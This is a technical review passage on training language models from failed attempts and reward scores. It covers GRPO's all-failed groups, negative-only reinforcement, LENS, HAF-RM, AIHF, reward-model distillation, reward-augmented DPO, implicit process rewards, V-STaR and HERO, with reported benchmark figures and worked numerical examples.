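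In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on one dataset and 62.3% on another. When the researchers varied the mix of desirable and undesirable answers, the model benefited more from the desirable ones.

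### When every attempt in a group fails

Reinforcement learning with a verifier doesn't need stored labels, because it checks new attempts as the policy makes them. The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a version of PPO without the network that estimates expected rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

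In the earlier example of four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, dividing by the standard deviation turns the pushes of +0.75 and −0.25 into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update for a prompt is the standard deviation multiplied by a direction away from the incorrect answers and towards the correct ones. With k successes among G answers, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G. The table gives its value for groups of eight.

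| Successes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 |

When every attempt fails, every reward is zero and so is the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that such a group contains no preference among its attempts. In the example of 100 tasks, GRPO would use the 240 failures on the partly solved tasks but learn nothing from the other 320, which are the same failures that DPO can't pair.

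Discarding the attempts at a problem when all of them fail wastes a lot of computation. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with 16 attempts at each problem. Nearly 45% of these groups of 16 had no correct answer early in training, and about 35% had none at the end.

Partial credit gives the attempts different scores, but GRPO can then reinforce a failed attempt just because the rest of its group was worse, as *CoRPO* (2025) describes. If a judge gives four wrong answers scores of −1, −1, −1 and −0.6, the last answer is above the average of −0.9, so GRPO makes it more likely.

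### Training on failures alone

A simpler way to use an all-failed group is to give every failure a reward of −1 and leave out the comparison with the group. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) went further and discarded every success when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts at each. They had to switch off the usual normalisation, which would have turned the identical rewards of −1 into zero.

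The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one try and the percentage solved at least once in 256 tries. AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 problems.

| Trained on | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
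| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on failures alone gave most of the first-try improvement that GRPO and PPO gave. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, which matters when the model gets many tries. Training on successes alone concentrated the model's answers on a few solutions, and with 256 tries the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model.

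The result doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. After 256 tries on MATH, the failures-only model solved the same share as the starting model. On AIME it solved 16 problems instead of 14, which is too small a difference to mean much. Zhu and colleagues describe the training as refining what the model already knows. A second experiment with Qwen3-4B supports this description. With the model's long-reasoning mode switched off, training on failures raised its first-try score on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% that the starting model reached with the mode on.

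### Where the probability goes

A penalty lowers the probability of a wrong answer, but doesn't control which other answers become more likely. Zhu and colleagues calculated how the penalty changes token scores when the model writes token y in a failed answer. The score of y falls in proportion to p(y) × (1 − p(y)), where p is the probability the model gives a token, and the score of every other token v rises in proportion to p(v) × p(y). Among the other tokens, those the model already favours therefore gain the most, whether or not they are right.

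Suppose the policy chooses among four tokens, and only one leads to a correct answer. The table shows how the probabilities change over three penalties, each applied to the most likely token at that point. The steps are much larger than in real training, and each token's score can change separately.

| Token | Start | After penalising A | After penalising B | After penalising A again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
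| Wrong token A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Wrong token B | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Right token | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Wrong token C | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The first penalty mostly raises the probability of another wrong token, B. The policy then writes B, fails and is penalised again, and after three penalties the right token is the most likely. This process depends on the policy continuing to make new attempts, so that each new most likely token gets tested. A fixed dataset can't provide this test, because the answer that gains probability may never appear in it. Likelihood displacement can do lasting harm in DPO for the same reason.

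The right token must also start with a reasonable probability. If it had started at 0.001, the first penalty would have raised its score by 0.003, compared with 0.3 in the table. Penalising failures works worst on the problems that a model never solves, where it is most needed, because the right steps there are often this unlikely.

The evidence broadly fits this account. Zhu and colleagues obtained their results with Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics, and they caution that other models may respond differently. In their experiments, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on failures alone, but not when they added the successes back at a tenth of the usual weight.

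Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether penalties steer a model in a consistent direction. They collected a fully trained model's answers to new prompts. Then, for each saved copy of the model from earlier in training, they calculated whether the penalties were making those answers more or less likely.

When Llama 3.2 models were trained only on unwanted answers, to make them forget those answers, the penalties consistently pushed the models towards their final answers. So penalties alone can move a model towards particular answers. This doesn't show that those answers are good, because the measure takes the model's final answers as its target whether they are right or wrong.

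The pattern reversed when successes were available. In PPO and GRPO, the successes pushed the model towards its final answers and the penalties pushed it away from them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties keep the policy exploring instead of settling too soon. In DPO, the rejected answers pushed the model away from its final answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompt early in training, and towards them later. Leaving out the rejected answers early on still lowered the win rate, so they were useful even while they pushed the model away from its final answers.

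Results from training on failures alone may therefore not carry over to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model trains on failures and successes together.

### Telling one failure from another

When every attempt in a group fails, some methods look for differences between the attempts instead of penalising them all equally. LENS, a method by Feng and colleagues, gives a larger penalty to wrong answers that the policy was more confident in.

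They derive the penalty by treating the policy as a kind of reward model. If a question has several correct answers and the policy chooses evenly among them, each has a probability of D, where D is 1 divided by the number of correct answers. An answer's probability divided by D then serves as an estimate of the chance that it is correct. Fitting this estimate to the verifier's marks gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of

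−p / (D − p),

where p is the answer's probability. In practice, LENS uses the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so that long answers don't all end up near zero. In an all-failed group, D is unknown, and LENS sets it to twice the highest p in the group.

Suppose three wrong answers have average token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Then D is 1.8, and the weights are −1, −0.8 and −0.5. LENS subtracts the group's average weight, which leaves about −0.23, −0.03 and +0.27, and then scales all three down. The group now has a gradient, but it makes the third answer more likely even though the verifier rejected it. These weights spread the policy's attempts more widely, which may help it find a success later, but they don't indicate which answer was closest to being right.

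Feng and colleagues compared LENS with GRPO on the MATH test problems, averaging two training runs.

| Model | Method | 1 try | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 54.1% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LENS | 56.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO | 67.1% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LENS | 68.6% | 84.4% |

LENS also changes the penalties in groups with some successes, so the two changes were tested separately on Llama with a different training set. GRPO scored 56.9% on the first try. Changing only the all-failed groups raised this to 58.1%, and the full method reached 58.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from the all-failed groups, which GRPO ignores, but that part is only 1.2 points and each figure comes from a single run.

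Feng and colleagues describe other approaches from the same period. Some take the baseline from outside the group, so that every attempt in an all-failed group falls below it and is penalised. Another samples more attempts on hard problems to find a success, instead of learning without one.

More recent work looks for better ways to identify useful failures. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard prompts often go unsolved for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable. Rewards stay at zero until then, so they can't be used to predict the change. Its method, NAPO, ranks failed answers by how uncertain the policy was near the beginning, and uses the ranking to create a gradient. *LatentRevise* (2026) also tries to recover a training signal from prompts where no attempt passes.

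The kind of failure seems to matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses teach a model much more than random wrong answers do, and therefore trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Penalising a whole answer also does the most unintended harm when the answer is a near miss, because so much of it is sound.

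### Contrasts within one failed attempt

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured this damage in GRPO, using mathematical questions for which only some of eight answers were correct. For each question, the experiment made a single update from the same starting weights and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. Their likelihood rose least on questions where the failed answers were partly correct, which suggests that penalising a whole failed answer also holds back the sound steps it shares with a correct one.

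Per-step DPO can find the bad step only if some continuations from earlier steps succeed. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead compare two groups of steps within a single failed run, which needs no successes. Steps that repeat the previous command or trigger an error message count as bad, and the rest count as effective. They average the model's hidden vectors over each group and use the difference to estimate a direction from bad steps to effective ones. When the agent attempts a similar task, they add a vector in that direction to its hidden vectors as it writes.

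This approach steers the model without changing its weights, so it isn't a training method like DPO or GRPO. The tests covered four simulated environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop, and combined contrasts within a failed run with contrasts between successful and failed runs where both existed. With the two kinds of contrast together, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 30.6 to 36.3, and the smaller MiniCPM3-4B's rose from 22.6 to 28.9. Contrasts within a failed run worked well in ALFWorld, where agents often get stuck on individual actions, while contrasts between runs were more useful in WebShop, which depends more on the overall plan.

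The rules for finding bad steps are crude. An agent that pursues the wrong goal with valid commands never repeats itself or triggers an error, so the rules find no bad step in its failed run to contrast with a better one.

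## Training on reward scores and preference pairs together

A preference pair shows which of two answers is better, and a reward score shows roughly how good each one is. Researchers use "hybrid" for several very different ways of combining training signals. The table lists three of them.

| Design | What it combines | What happens to the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| One network with two losses | The reward-model loss and the DPO loss, on the same pairs | Training lowers both its score and its probability relative to the chosen answer |
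| One objective with two kinds of data | Preference pairs and demonstrations, which are examples of good answers | It loses to the chosen answer as usual, and the policy's own answers become extra rejected answers, with demonstrations as the chosen ones |
| A direct loss informed by scores | DPO's implicit reward and scores from a reward model or judge | Training lowers it only as far as its score justifies, or treats it as the chosen answer when the prompt asks for that level of quality |

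HyPO, described earlier, is a hybrid only in how it treats the reference model, and it uses no scores.

### A reward model that keeps its token probabilities

An ordinary reward model has a score layer in place of the layer that produces token probabilities. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, keep both layers. The two layers read the same hidden vectors, and training reduces the combined loss

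−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + α × (DPO loss),

where r is the output of the score layer and α sets the weight of the DPO term.

Suppose the score layer already scores the chosen answer 3 points above the rejected one. Its loss is only 0.05, so an ordinary reward model would learn little more from the pair. If the chosen answer's implicit reward is only 0.3 higher, the DPO loss is still 0.55, and the pair still changes the shared layers. Liu and colleagues argue that a single score per answer gives those layers too little training signal, whereas the DPO term depends on the probability of every token. They also suggest that the DPO term keeps the hidden vectors from degrading during reward training.

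They trained separately on five public preference datasets, which ranged from about 8,700 to 47,600 pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the five datasets.

| Starting model | DPO's implicit reward | Ordinary reward model | HAF-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 68.6 | 69.5 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B base | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.8 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 75.9 | 73.2 | 76.5 |

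All three methods used the same pairs, so extra data can't explain HAF-RM's gain over the ordinary reward model. About 30% to 47% of that gain, depending on the starting model, came from one safety dataset, Beaver Safe. DPO's implicit reward did best on that dataset. With Mistral Instruct, it scored 92.7%, compared with 88.7% for HAF-RM and 80.8% for the ordinary model. HAF-RM's combined loss seems to capture part of what DPO learned from that dataset and the ordinary model missed.

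On unfamiliar data, HAF-RM's advantage over ordinary reward models varied with the test. When Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on others of the same broad kind, the average lead shrank to between 0.9 and 2.3 points. On related questions from RewardBench, it was 1.7 points for Phi-2 but 6.8 and 7.8 points for the two Mistral models. (The paper prints 8.35 for Phi-2, which is the sum of five differences rather than their mean, 1.67.) HAF-RM's lead over DPO's implicit reward was far larger, because the implicit reward's accuracy fell to around 50% on much of the unfamiliar data.

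These figures measure how well a reward model ranks answers. A developer still has to train a policy against that model, and still has to pair a failed attempt with a better answer to use it in either loss.

### Demonstrations and preferences in one objective

In RLHF, the reward model learns nothing directly from the demonstrations used to fine-tune the starting policy, although they also show what people want. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, call this under-utilisation of data. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), looks for the reward that maximises

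w × (log probability of the demonstrations) + (log probability of the preference labels),

where w is a weight. The first term uses the best policy for the reward in question, with the usual KL penalty. The second uses the Bradley-Terry model.

Training alternates between the policy and the reward model. The policy first takes some reinforcement learning steps against the current reward, then generates an answer. The next update trains the reward model to score a demonstration higher and the policy's answer lower, and also trains it on an ordinary preference pair. When w is zero, the demonstrations drop out and the method becomes two-stage RLHF.

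This pairs each new attempt with a demonstration if its prompt has one, much as ETO pairs an agent's failures with an expert's successes. AIHF treats the policy's answer as the worse of the two even when it is good. But once the policy produces the same mixture of answers as the demonstrators, the increases and decreases in the answers' probabilities cancel on average.

Li and colleagues illustrate under-utilisation with two equally good answers and β at 1. Suppose 100 demonstrations split evenly between the answers, while ten comparisons happen to favour the first by six to four. Fine-tuning gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The reward model trained on the comparisons then favours the first answer, and RLHF raises its probability to 0.6. AIHF pools the evidence and gets (50 + 6) / 110, or about 0.51. If the numbers are reversed, with ten demonstrations split six to four and 100 comparisons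 split evenly, the results are the same. RLHF gives 0.6 in both cases because it adds the rewards implied by each dataset, regardless of how much data supports each one.

RLHF also wastes information when the demonstrations omit some answers. Because it reweights the fine-tuned model, comparisons can do little to raise the probability of an answer that fine-tuning left with almost none, even if that answer often wins its comparisons.

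The pooling assumes that people write answers in the same proportions as they would choose them. It also changes the policy that training aims for. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and people write the first 70% of the time and prefer it 70% of the time. With unlimited data, AIHF gives the first answer a probability of 0.70, whereas RLHF with β at 1 gives it about 0.84, because RLHF starts from the demonstrations and then moves further towards the preferred answer. A developer who wants the policy to surpass its demonstrators may prefer the RLHF result.

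### Experiments with AIHF

For the smaller experiments, Li and colleagues took 10,000 chosen answers from the Helpful and Harmless dataset as demonstrations and used other parts of the dataset as preference pairs. They trained Pythia-1B and scored the results with an independent reward model.

| Method | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 0.75 | 0.80 |
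| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF did better with 5,000 pairs than RLHF did with 10,000, and doubling AIHF's pairs hardly changed its score. Both methods had the same demonstrations, which RLHF used for fine-tuning, so the comparison tests how each method used the data. But people had already preferred each demonstration to another answer, so the result doesn't mean that a developer could replace preference labels with whatever example answers were available.

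The larger experiments started from a Mistral-7B model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of generated conversations. AIHF trained on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations, and averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks. DPO averaged 63.2%, and DPO with an added fine-tuning term on the demonstrations averaged 64.3%, so this much simpler method achieved most of AIHF's gain over DPO. AIHF also had the advantage of training on newly written answers. Li and colleagues couldn't run PPO on their hardware, so they used online DPO for the policy steps. The baseline they labelled "RLHF" in this experiment was Zephyr-7B-beta, which was also trained with DPO.

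AIHF's reward model scored 72.6% on RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for an ordinary reward model trained only on UltraFeedback. The net gain came entirely from the reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while accuracy fell slightly on both groups of chat questions. AIHF's reward model also trained on demonstrations from UltraChat, so this comparison shows that demonstrations can improve a reward model, but not that AIHF learns more from the same preference pairs.

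A test with simulated robots favoured AIHF in a different way, because the preference pairs came from mediocre runs and the demonstrations from expert ones. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the better run in each pair averaged a reward of about 3,020 and the demonstrations about 3,560. RLHF's reward model was not trained on the expert runs, so it had little information about excellent performance. AIHF outperformed RLHF on all three robots, even though RLHF started from a policy that imitated the experts and AIHF from a random one.

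Training a reward model may help even when no preference pairs have been collected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, compares two methods that treat UltraChat demonstrations as chosen answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones. SPIN trains the policy on these pairs with a DPO loss, while the other method first fits a reward model to them. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions marked out of 10, the starting model scored 5.37. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second, while the method with a reward model reached 6.33 and then 6.60. Two rounds with one starting model are limited evidence, but they suggest that an explicit reward model can make this kind of training more stable.

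### Distilling a reward model into DPO

With only one label for each pair, a flexible policy can always reduce the DPO loss by widening the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that if no answer appears in more than one pair and each answer's probability can change separately, the loss approaches its minimum only as the rejected answers' probabilities approach zero. The chosen answers only need probabilities above zero. A larger β slows this, but the rejected answers' probabilities still approach zero.

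Their remedy sets a finite target for the margin. They train an explicit reward model on the preference data, then train the policy to copy the difference between its scores. This copying is called distillation, and the loss for two answers A and B is

[(r(A) − r(B)) − (implicit reward of A − implicit reward of B)]².

In the pair used earlier to explain DPO, the implicit rewards were +0.2 and −0.1, a margin of 0.3. If the reward model's scores also differ by 0.3, the distillation loss is zero and training on the pair stops. The DPO loss would still be 0.55, and its gradient would keep widening the margin. If the margin were 0.8, the distillation loss would be 0.25, and training would narrow the margin.

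Distillation controls the margin but not each answer's probability, so likelihood displacement is still possible. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation gives the same policy as RLHF when the training pairs cover every possible answer, which no real dataset does. They therefore test adding a penalty on policies that give a low probability to answers the reference model would often write.

Once the reward model exists, the loss needs no preference labels and works on any two answers to the same prompt, including two failed attempts. If the reward model scores them −1.0 and −1.4, training makes the first failure more likely relative to the second. The policy doesn't have to generate answers during training, and a developer can compute all the scores once in advance. The reward model can also be much larger than the policy.

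To test robustness, Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and treated its scores as correct. They used it to relabel the pairs and later to score the policies. They selected sets of 30,000 relabelled pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% between sets. The reward model tended to favour longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading.

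Distillation beat both DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, whenever the longer summary won half the time or less. The new reward models learned from the same 30,000 pairs as the policies, so extra labels can't explain this. An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different preference for length, did best on the misleading sets. During training, the policy matched whichever model was closest to its own implicit reward on each batch. The ensemble used no extra labels either, but its designers built it knowing that length was the source of the bias, which a developer facing an unknown bias couldn't do.

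The gain almost disappeared on data without an artificial bias. When a Gemini model judged answers on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, distillation with a single reward model and DPO each won 48.2% of the time, and the rest were ties. Distillation with the ensemble won 49.7% to DPO's 46.9%. Swamy and colleagues got a much larger gain from a reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy, but they used it to label newly written summaries. The difference suggests that a reward model helps more by judging new answers than by rescoring old ones, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

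NVIDIA had developed a similar loss for Nemotron-4, a family of models released in 2024. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) expands it into a framework that includes DPO and some reinforcement learning algorithms as special cases. The framework trains the difference in implicit reward between two answers to match the difference in their scores from an explicit reward model, and adds a setting that scales the score difference. This setting matters when scores come from a judge who marks out of 10. If two answers are marked 9 and 8, a setting of 0.3 turns the difference of 1 into a target margin of 0.3.

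### Asking for an answer with a given score

Scores can also go into the prompt, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts with two good answers, one scored 9 and the other 8. With only this pair, the best policy under the DPO loss always writes the first answer, although the second is nearly as good. The opposite problem occurs when an answer scored 9 and another scored 1 each beat an answer scored 0, because the loss is the same for any split of probability between the two winners.

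The method turns each preference pair into two by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "generate responses of score 9". An answer with score s then gets a new reward of −(g − s)², where g is the requested score.

| Requested score | Reward of the answer scored 9 | Reward of the answer scored 8 | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | The one scored 9 |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | The one scored 8 |

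DPO trains on both versions. After training, the developer always requests the highest score, 10. The policy has to learn what such an answer looks like from the differences between answers at other levels, so the rejected answer serves as an example of quality 8 instead of something to avoid altogether. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect the loss directly, since a pair scored 9 and 2 would produce the same kind of labels with different numbers in the prompts.

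Zhang and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, which includes GPT-4's scores. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Half relabelled" means they applied the method to half the pairs and discarded the rest, so the training set stayed the same size.

| Model | Before training | DPO | Half relabelled | All relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 21.5% | 29.6% | 31.2% |
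| Gemma-2-9B-It | 49.2% | 50.7% | 53.1% | 59.3% |

With half the prompts, Qwen kept most of its gain, so that gain didn't depend on doubling the dataset, but Gemma lost more than two thirds of its gain. On Arena-Hard, ordinary DPO lowered Qwen's score from 24.3% to 21.9% and Gemma's from 42.8% to 35.8%, while the full relabelled set raised them to 30.1% and 43.9%. Gains on six academic benchmarks were much smaller. Four of the five models tested averaged 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than with ordinary DPO, and Mistral averaged 0.3 points lower.

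The method also reduced the unlearning it was designed to prevent. On held-out pairs, ordinary DPO substantially lowered Qwen's probability of writing rejected answers that had scored above 5. After training on relabelled pairs, the probability was only slightly lower than in the original model.

Zhang and colleagues also implemented NVIDIA's reward-aware loss for comparison. It scored 20.3% with Qwen and 43.1% with Gemma, both below ordinary DPO. This may partly reflect their settings, since they ran the competing method themselves and its results depend on the scale of the reward scores.

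### Errors and outside knowledge in the scores

Using an explicit reward model reintroduces its mistakes into training. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the open model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0%. The implicit reward of a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4%, so going without an explicit model doesn't avoid the problem. But the errors enter training in different ways. If a rater prefers answer A and the reward model scores B higher, DPO favours A and distillation favours B. Distillation therefore corrects some of the raters' mistakes but also overrides some of their correct judgements.

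Zhang and colleagues also varied the quality of the scorer. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate five answers to each of 19,800 prompts, then selected the best and worst using either PairRM, a small reward model, or the much stronger ArmoRM. The figures are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) | ArmoRM (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
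| Ordinary pairs | 41.8% | 42.3% |
| Requests for the chosen answer's score only | 44.7% | 48.7% |
| Requests for both answers' scores | 48.2% | – |

Requesting the rejected answer's score helped when PairRM scored the answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PairRM being the weaker scorer, which means it rejects more answers that are actually good. With ArmoRM, the method gained 6.4 points without treating any rejected answer as the chosen one, so protecting good rejected answers can't be the only reason the method works.

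Better scores can also contain information that the pairs don't. Scores from GPT-4 and ArmoRM reflect what those models learned in their own training, and a policy trained on the scores may benefit from that even if it uses the pairs no better than DPO does. In these tests, ordinary DPO used the same scorer's rankings but not its scores.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by training Qwen with ordinary DPO and using its implicit rewards as the scores. They then relabelled the pairs and trained again from the original Qwen model. The resulting model scored 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 28.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 31.2% and 30.1% using GPT-4's scores, and 21.5% and 21.9% with ordinary DPO. Because the implicit rewards added no outside judgements to the preference labels, the experiment is good evidence that ordinary DPO had not used all the information in the pairs. However, it covered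 only one model and took two rounds of training.

The implicit rewards still came from pairs with a known winner. When both attempts failed and nobody has compared them, the scores alone determine which one training favours, so the scorer's accuracy on failed attempts matters most.

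## Reward models trained on failed attempts

A reward model can learn from failed attempts that DPO can't use, because it needs only a label or score for each attempt, not a better answer to the same prompt. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with eight attempts each, the reward model could train on all 560 failures, including the 320 from tasks with no successful attempt. KTO also learns from labels on individual attempts, but it trains the policy directly, whereas a separate reward model can score new attempts.

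The simplest loss treats the score r as the log odds of success. The loss is −log σ(r) for a success and −log σ(−r) for a failure. If the network gives a failed attempt a score of 2, the loss is 2.13, and lowering the score to −2 cuts the loss to 0.13. The loss can be computed from a single answer because the network outputs the reward directly, so there is no β log Z(x) term to cancel.

The network still learns less from failures on unsolved tasks than their number suggests. If every attempt at a task failed, the network can fit the labels just by recognising that the task is hard. It would then give all the attempts the same low score, which doesn't help the policy improve. The network can rank these attempts only by applying what it learned from other tasks, where some attempts succeeded.

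### Step scores from outcome labels

The reward model can itself be a language model. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y) / ref(y)), as the score r in the loss above. This score is a sum over tokens, so it splits into one part for each step of a solution. The resulting implicit process reward model scores individual steps, although its training data had only one label per solution.

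They prove that the running total after any step is the q value introduced earlier, β × log(average of exp(r / β)) over the reference model's possible endings. The total lies between the average reward of those endings and the highest one. If half the endings have a reward of 1 and half have 0, the total is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.97 when β is 0.05, the value they used. At that setting, a step scores well as long as the solution can still end up correct. The proof concerns the reward the model has learned, so the step scores are only as good as that reward.

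To provide training data for the reward models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematical problems, and the final answers were checked. For the test, three language models wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in a sample from MATH, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions. Without selection, the three models averaged 39.1%.

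| Training method | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions | 50.4% |
| Success-or-failure loss | Single solutions | 48.4% |
| KTO loss | Single solutions | 45.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | Step labels from sampled continuations | 47.8% |

Math-Shepherd labels steps much as per-step DPO does, and it took about 39 times as much computation as the success-or-failure loss. DPO did best when it had all eight solutions to each problem. With only two, it was under-trained, because both were often right or both wrong. Two attempts give a usable pair, one right and one wrong, about half the time if the model solves each problem 45% of the time, but less than 10% of the time if it solves each problem 5% of the time. The success-or-failure loss improved the choice of solutions even with one solution per problem, which is direct evidence that unpaired labels reduce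 the amount of data needed, at least for choosing between mathematical solutions.

Training a model to judge solutions made it worse at writing them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of the test problems before training, 28.6% after training with the success-or-failure loss and 25.8% after DPO. These models are therefore useful as scorers but not as policies.

A model that picks good solutions may still be poor at finding the mistake in a bad one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, guess step labels from whether the final answer was right, then correct for the errors this introduces. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) includes this among several methods that avoid collecting step labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, FreePRM scored 53.0% and EurusPRM, which uses the implicit method, scored 31.3%. The two models had different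 training data, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

### A verifier trained with DPO

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO to train a verifier instead of a policy. It starts with a fine-tuned language model, the generator, that writes 16 solutions to each training problem. The correct solutions go into the data for fine-tuning the next version of the generator, while all solutions, right or wrong, go into the verifier's data. After three rounds, DPO trains the verifier on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. For a new problem, the generator writes many solutions and the verifier picks the one it gives the highest probability.

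This still requires pairs, but the training sets included a correct solution to every problem, so each failed attempt could be paired with one, as in ETO.

Hosseini and colleagues used V-STaR to train Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It improved accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming, compared with repeated rejection sampling and with an ordinary verifier. Some of the gain over rejection sampling comes from extra computation at test time, because V-STaR chose from 64 solutions while rejection sampling produced one.

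They also trained a more conventional verifier on the same data to classify solutions as correct or incorrect. On GSM8K, it couldn't make good use of more than four candidate solutions, while the DPO verifier continued to improve up to about 16. They trained only small add-on weights for both verifiers, so the result may not hold for full training. Over the first 2,000 training updates, the DPO verifier's ability to choose solutions rose sharply, but it became worse at solving problems itself, as the implicit process reward models did.

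### Combining a checker with a learned score

A strict checker gives every wrong answer a zero, while a reward model can tell wrong answers apart but makes more mistakes. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured both weaknesses in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, using 750 answers to mathematical problems whose answers are hard for a program to check.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
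|---|---|---|
| Strictest checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best checker | 68.4% | 0% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Their method, HERO, uses the checker to sort answers into right and wrong, and the reward model to rank answers within each group. For an answer with reward-model score s, the combined reward is

−a + 2a × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) if the checker rejects it, and

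1 − b + 2b × (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) if the checker accepts it.

The lowest and highest scores are those within the same group, and a and b set the width of each range. Suppose a and b are both 0.05, and four wrong answers have scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Their rewards are −0.05, −0.025, 0.025 and 0.05, while any correct answer gets a reward of at least 0.95. Even when all the attempts at a problem fail, their rewards differ, so GRPO can learn from them. HERO also gives up to twice the normal weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely.

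Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The table shows average accuracy on two kinds of test.

| Reward used in training | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Graded scores for wrong answers helped more than graded scores for correct ones. Adding graded scores for wrong answers while keeping a flat reward for correct ones raised accuracy from 62.2% to 68.4% on one of the hard-to-check tests. This supports the idea that failed attempts contain information that a pass-or-fail label loses. The gains were smaller on a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B, where HERO reached 40.1% on the easy-to-check tests and the best single reward reached 38.1%.

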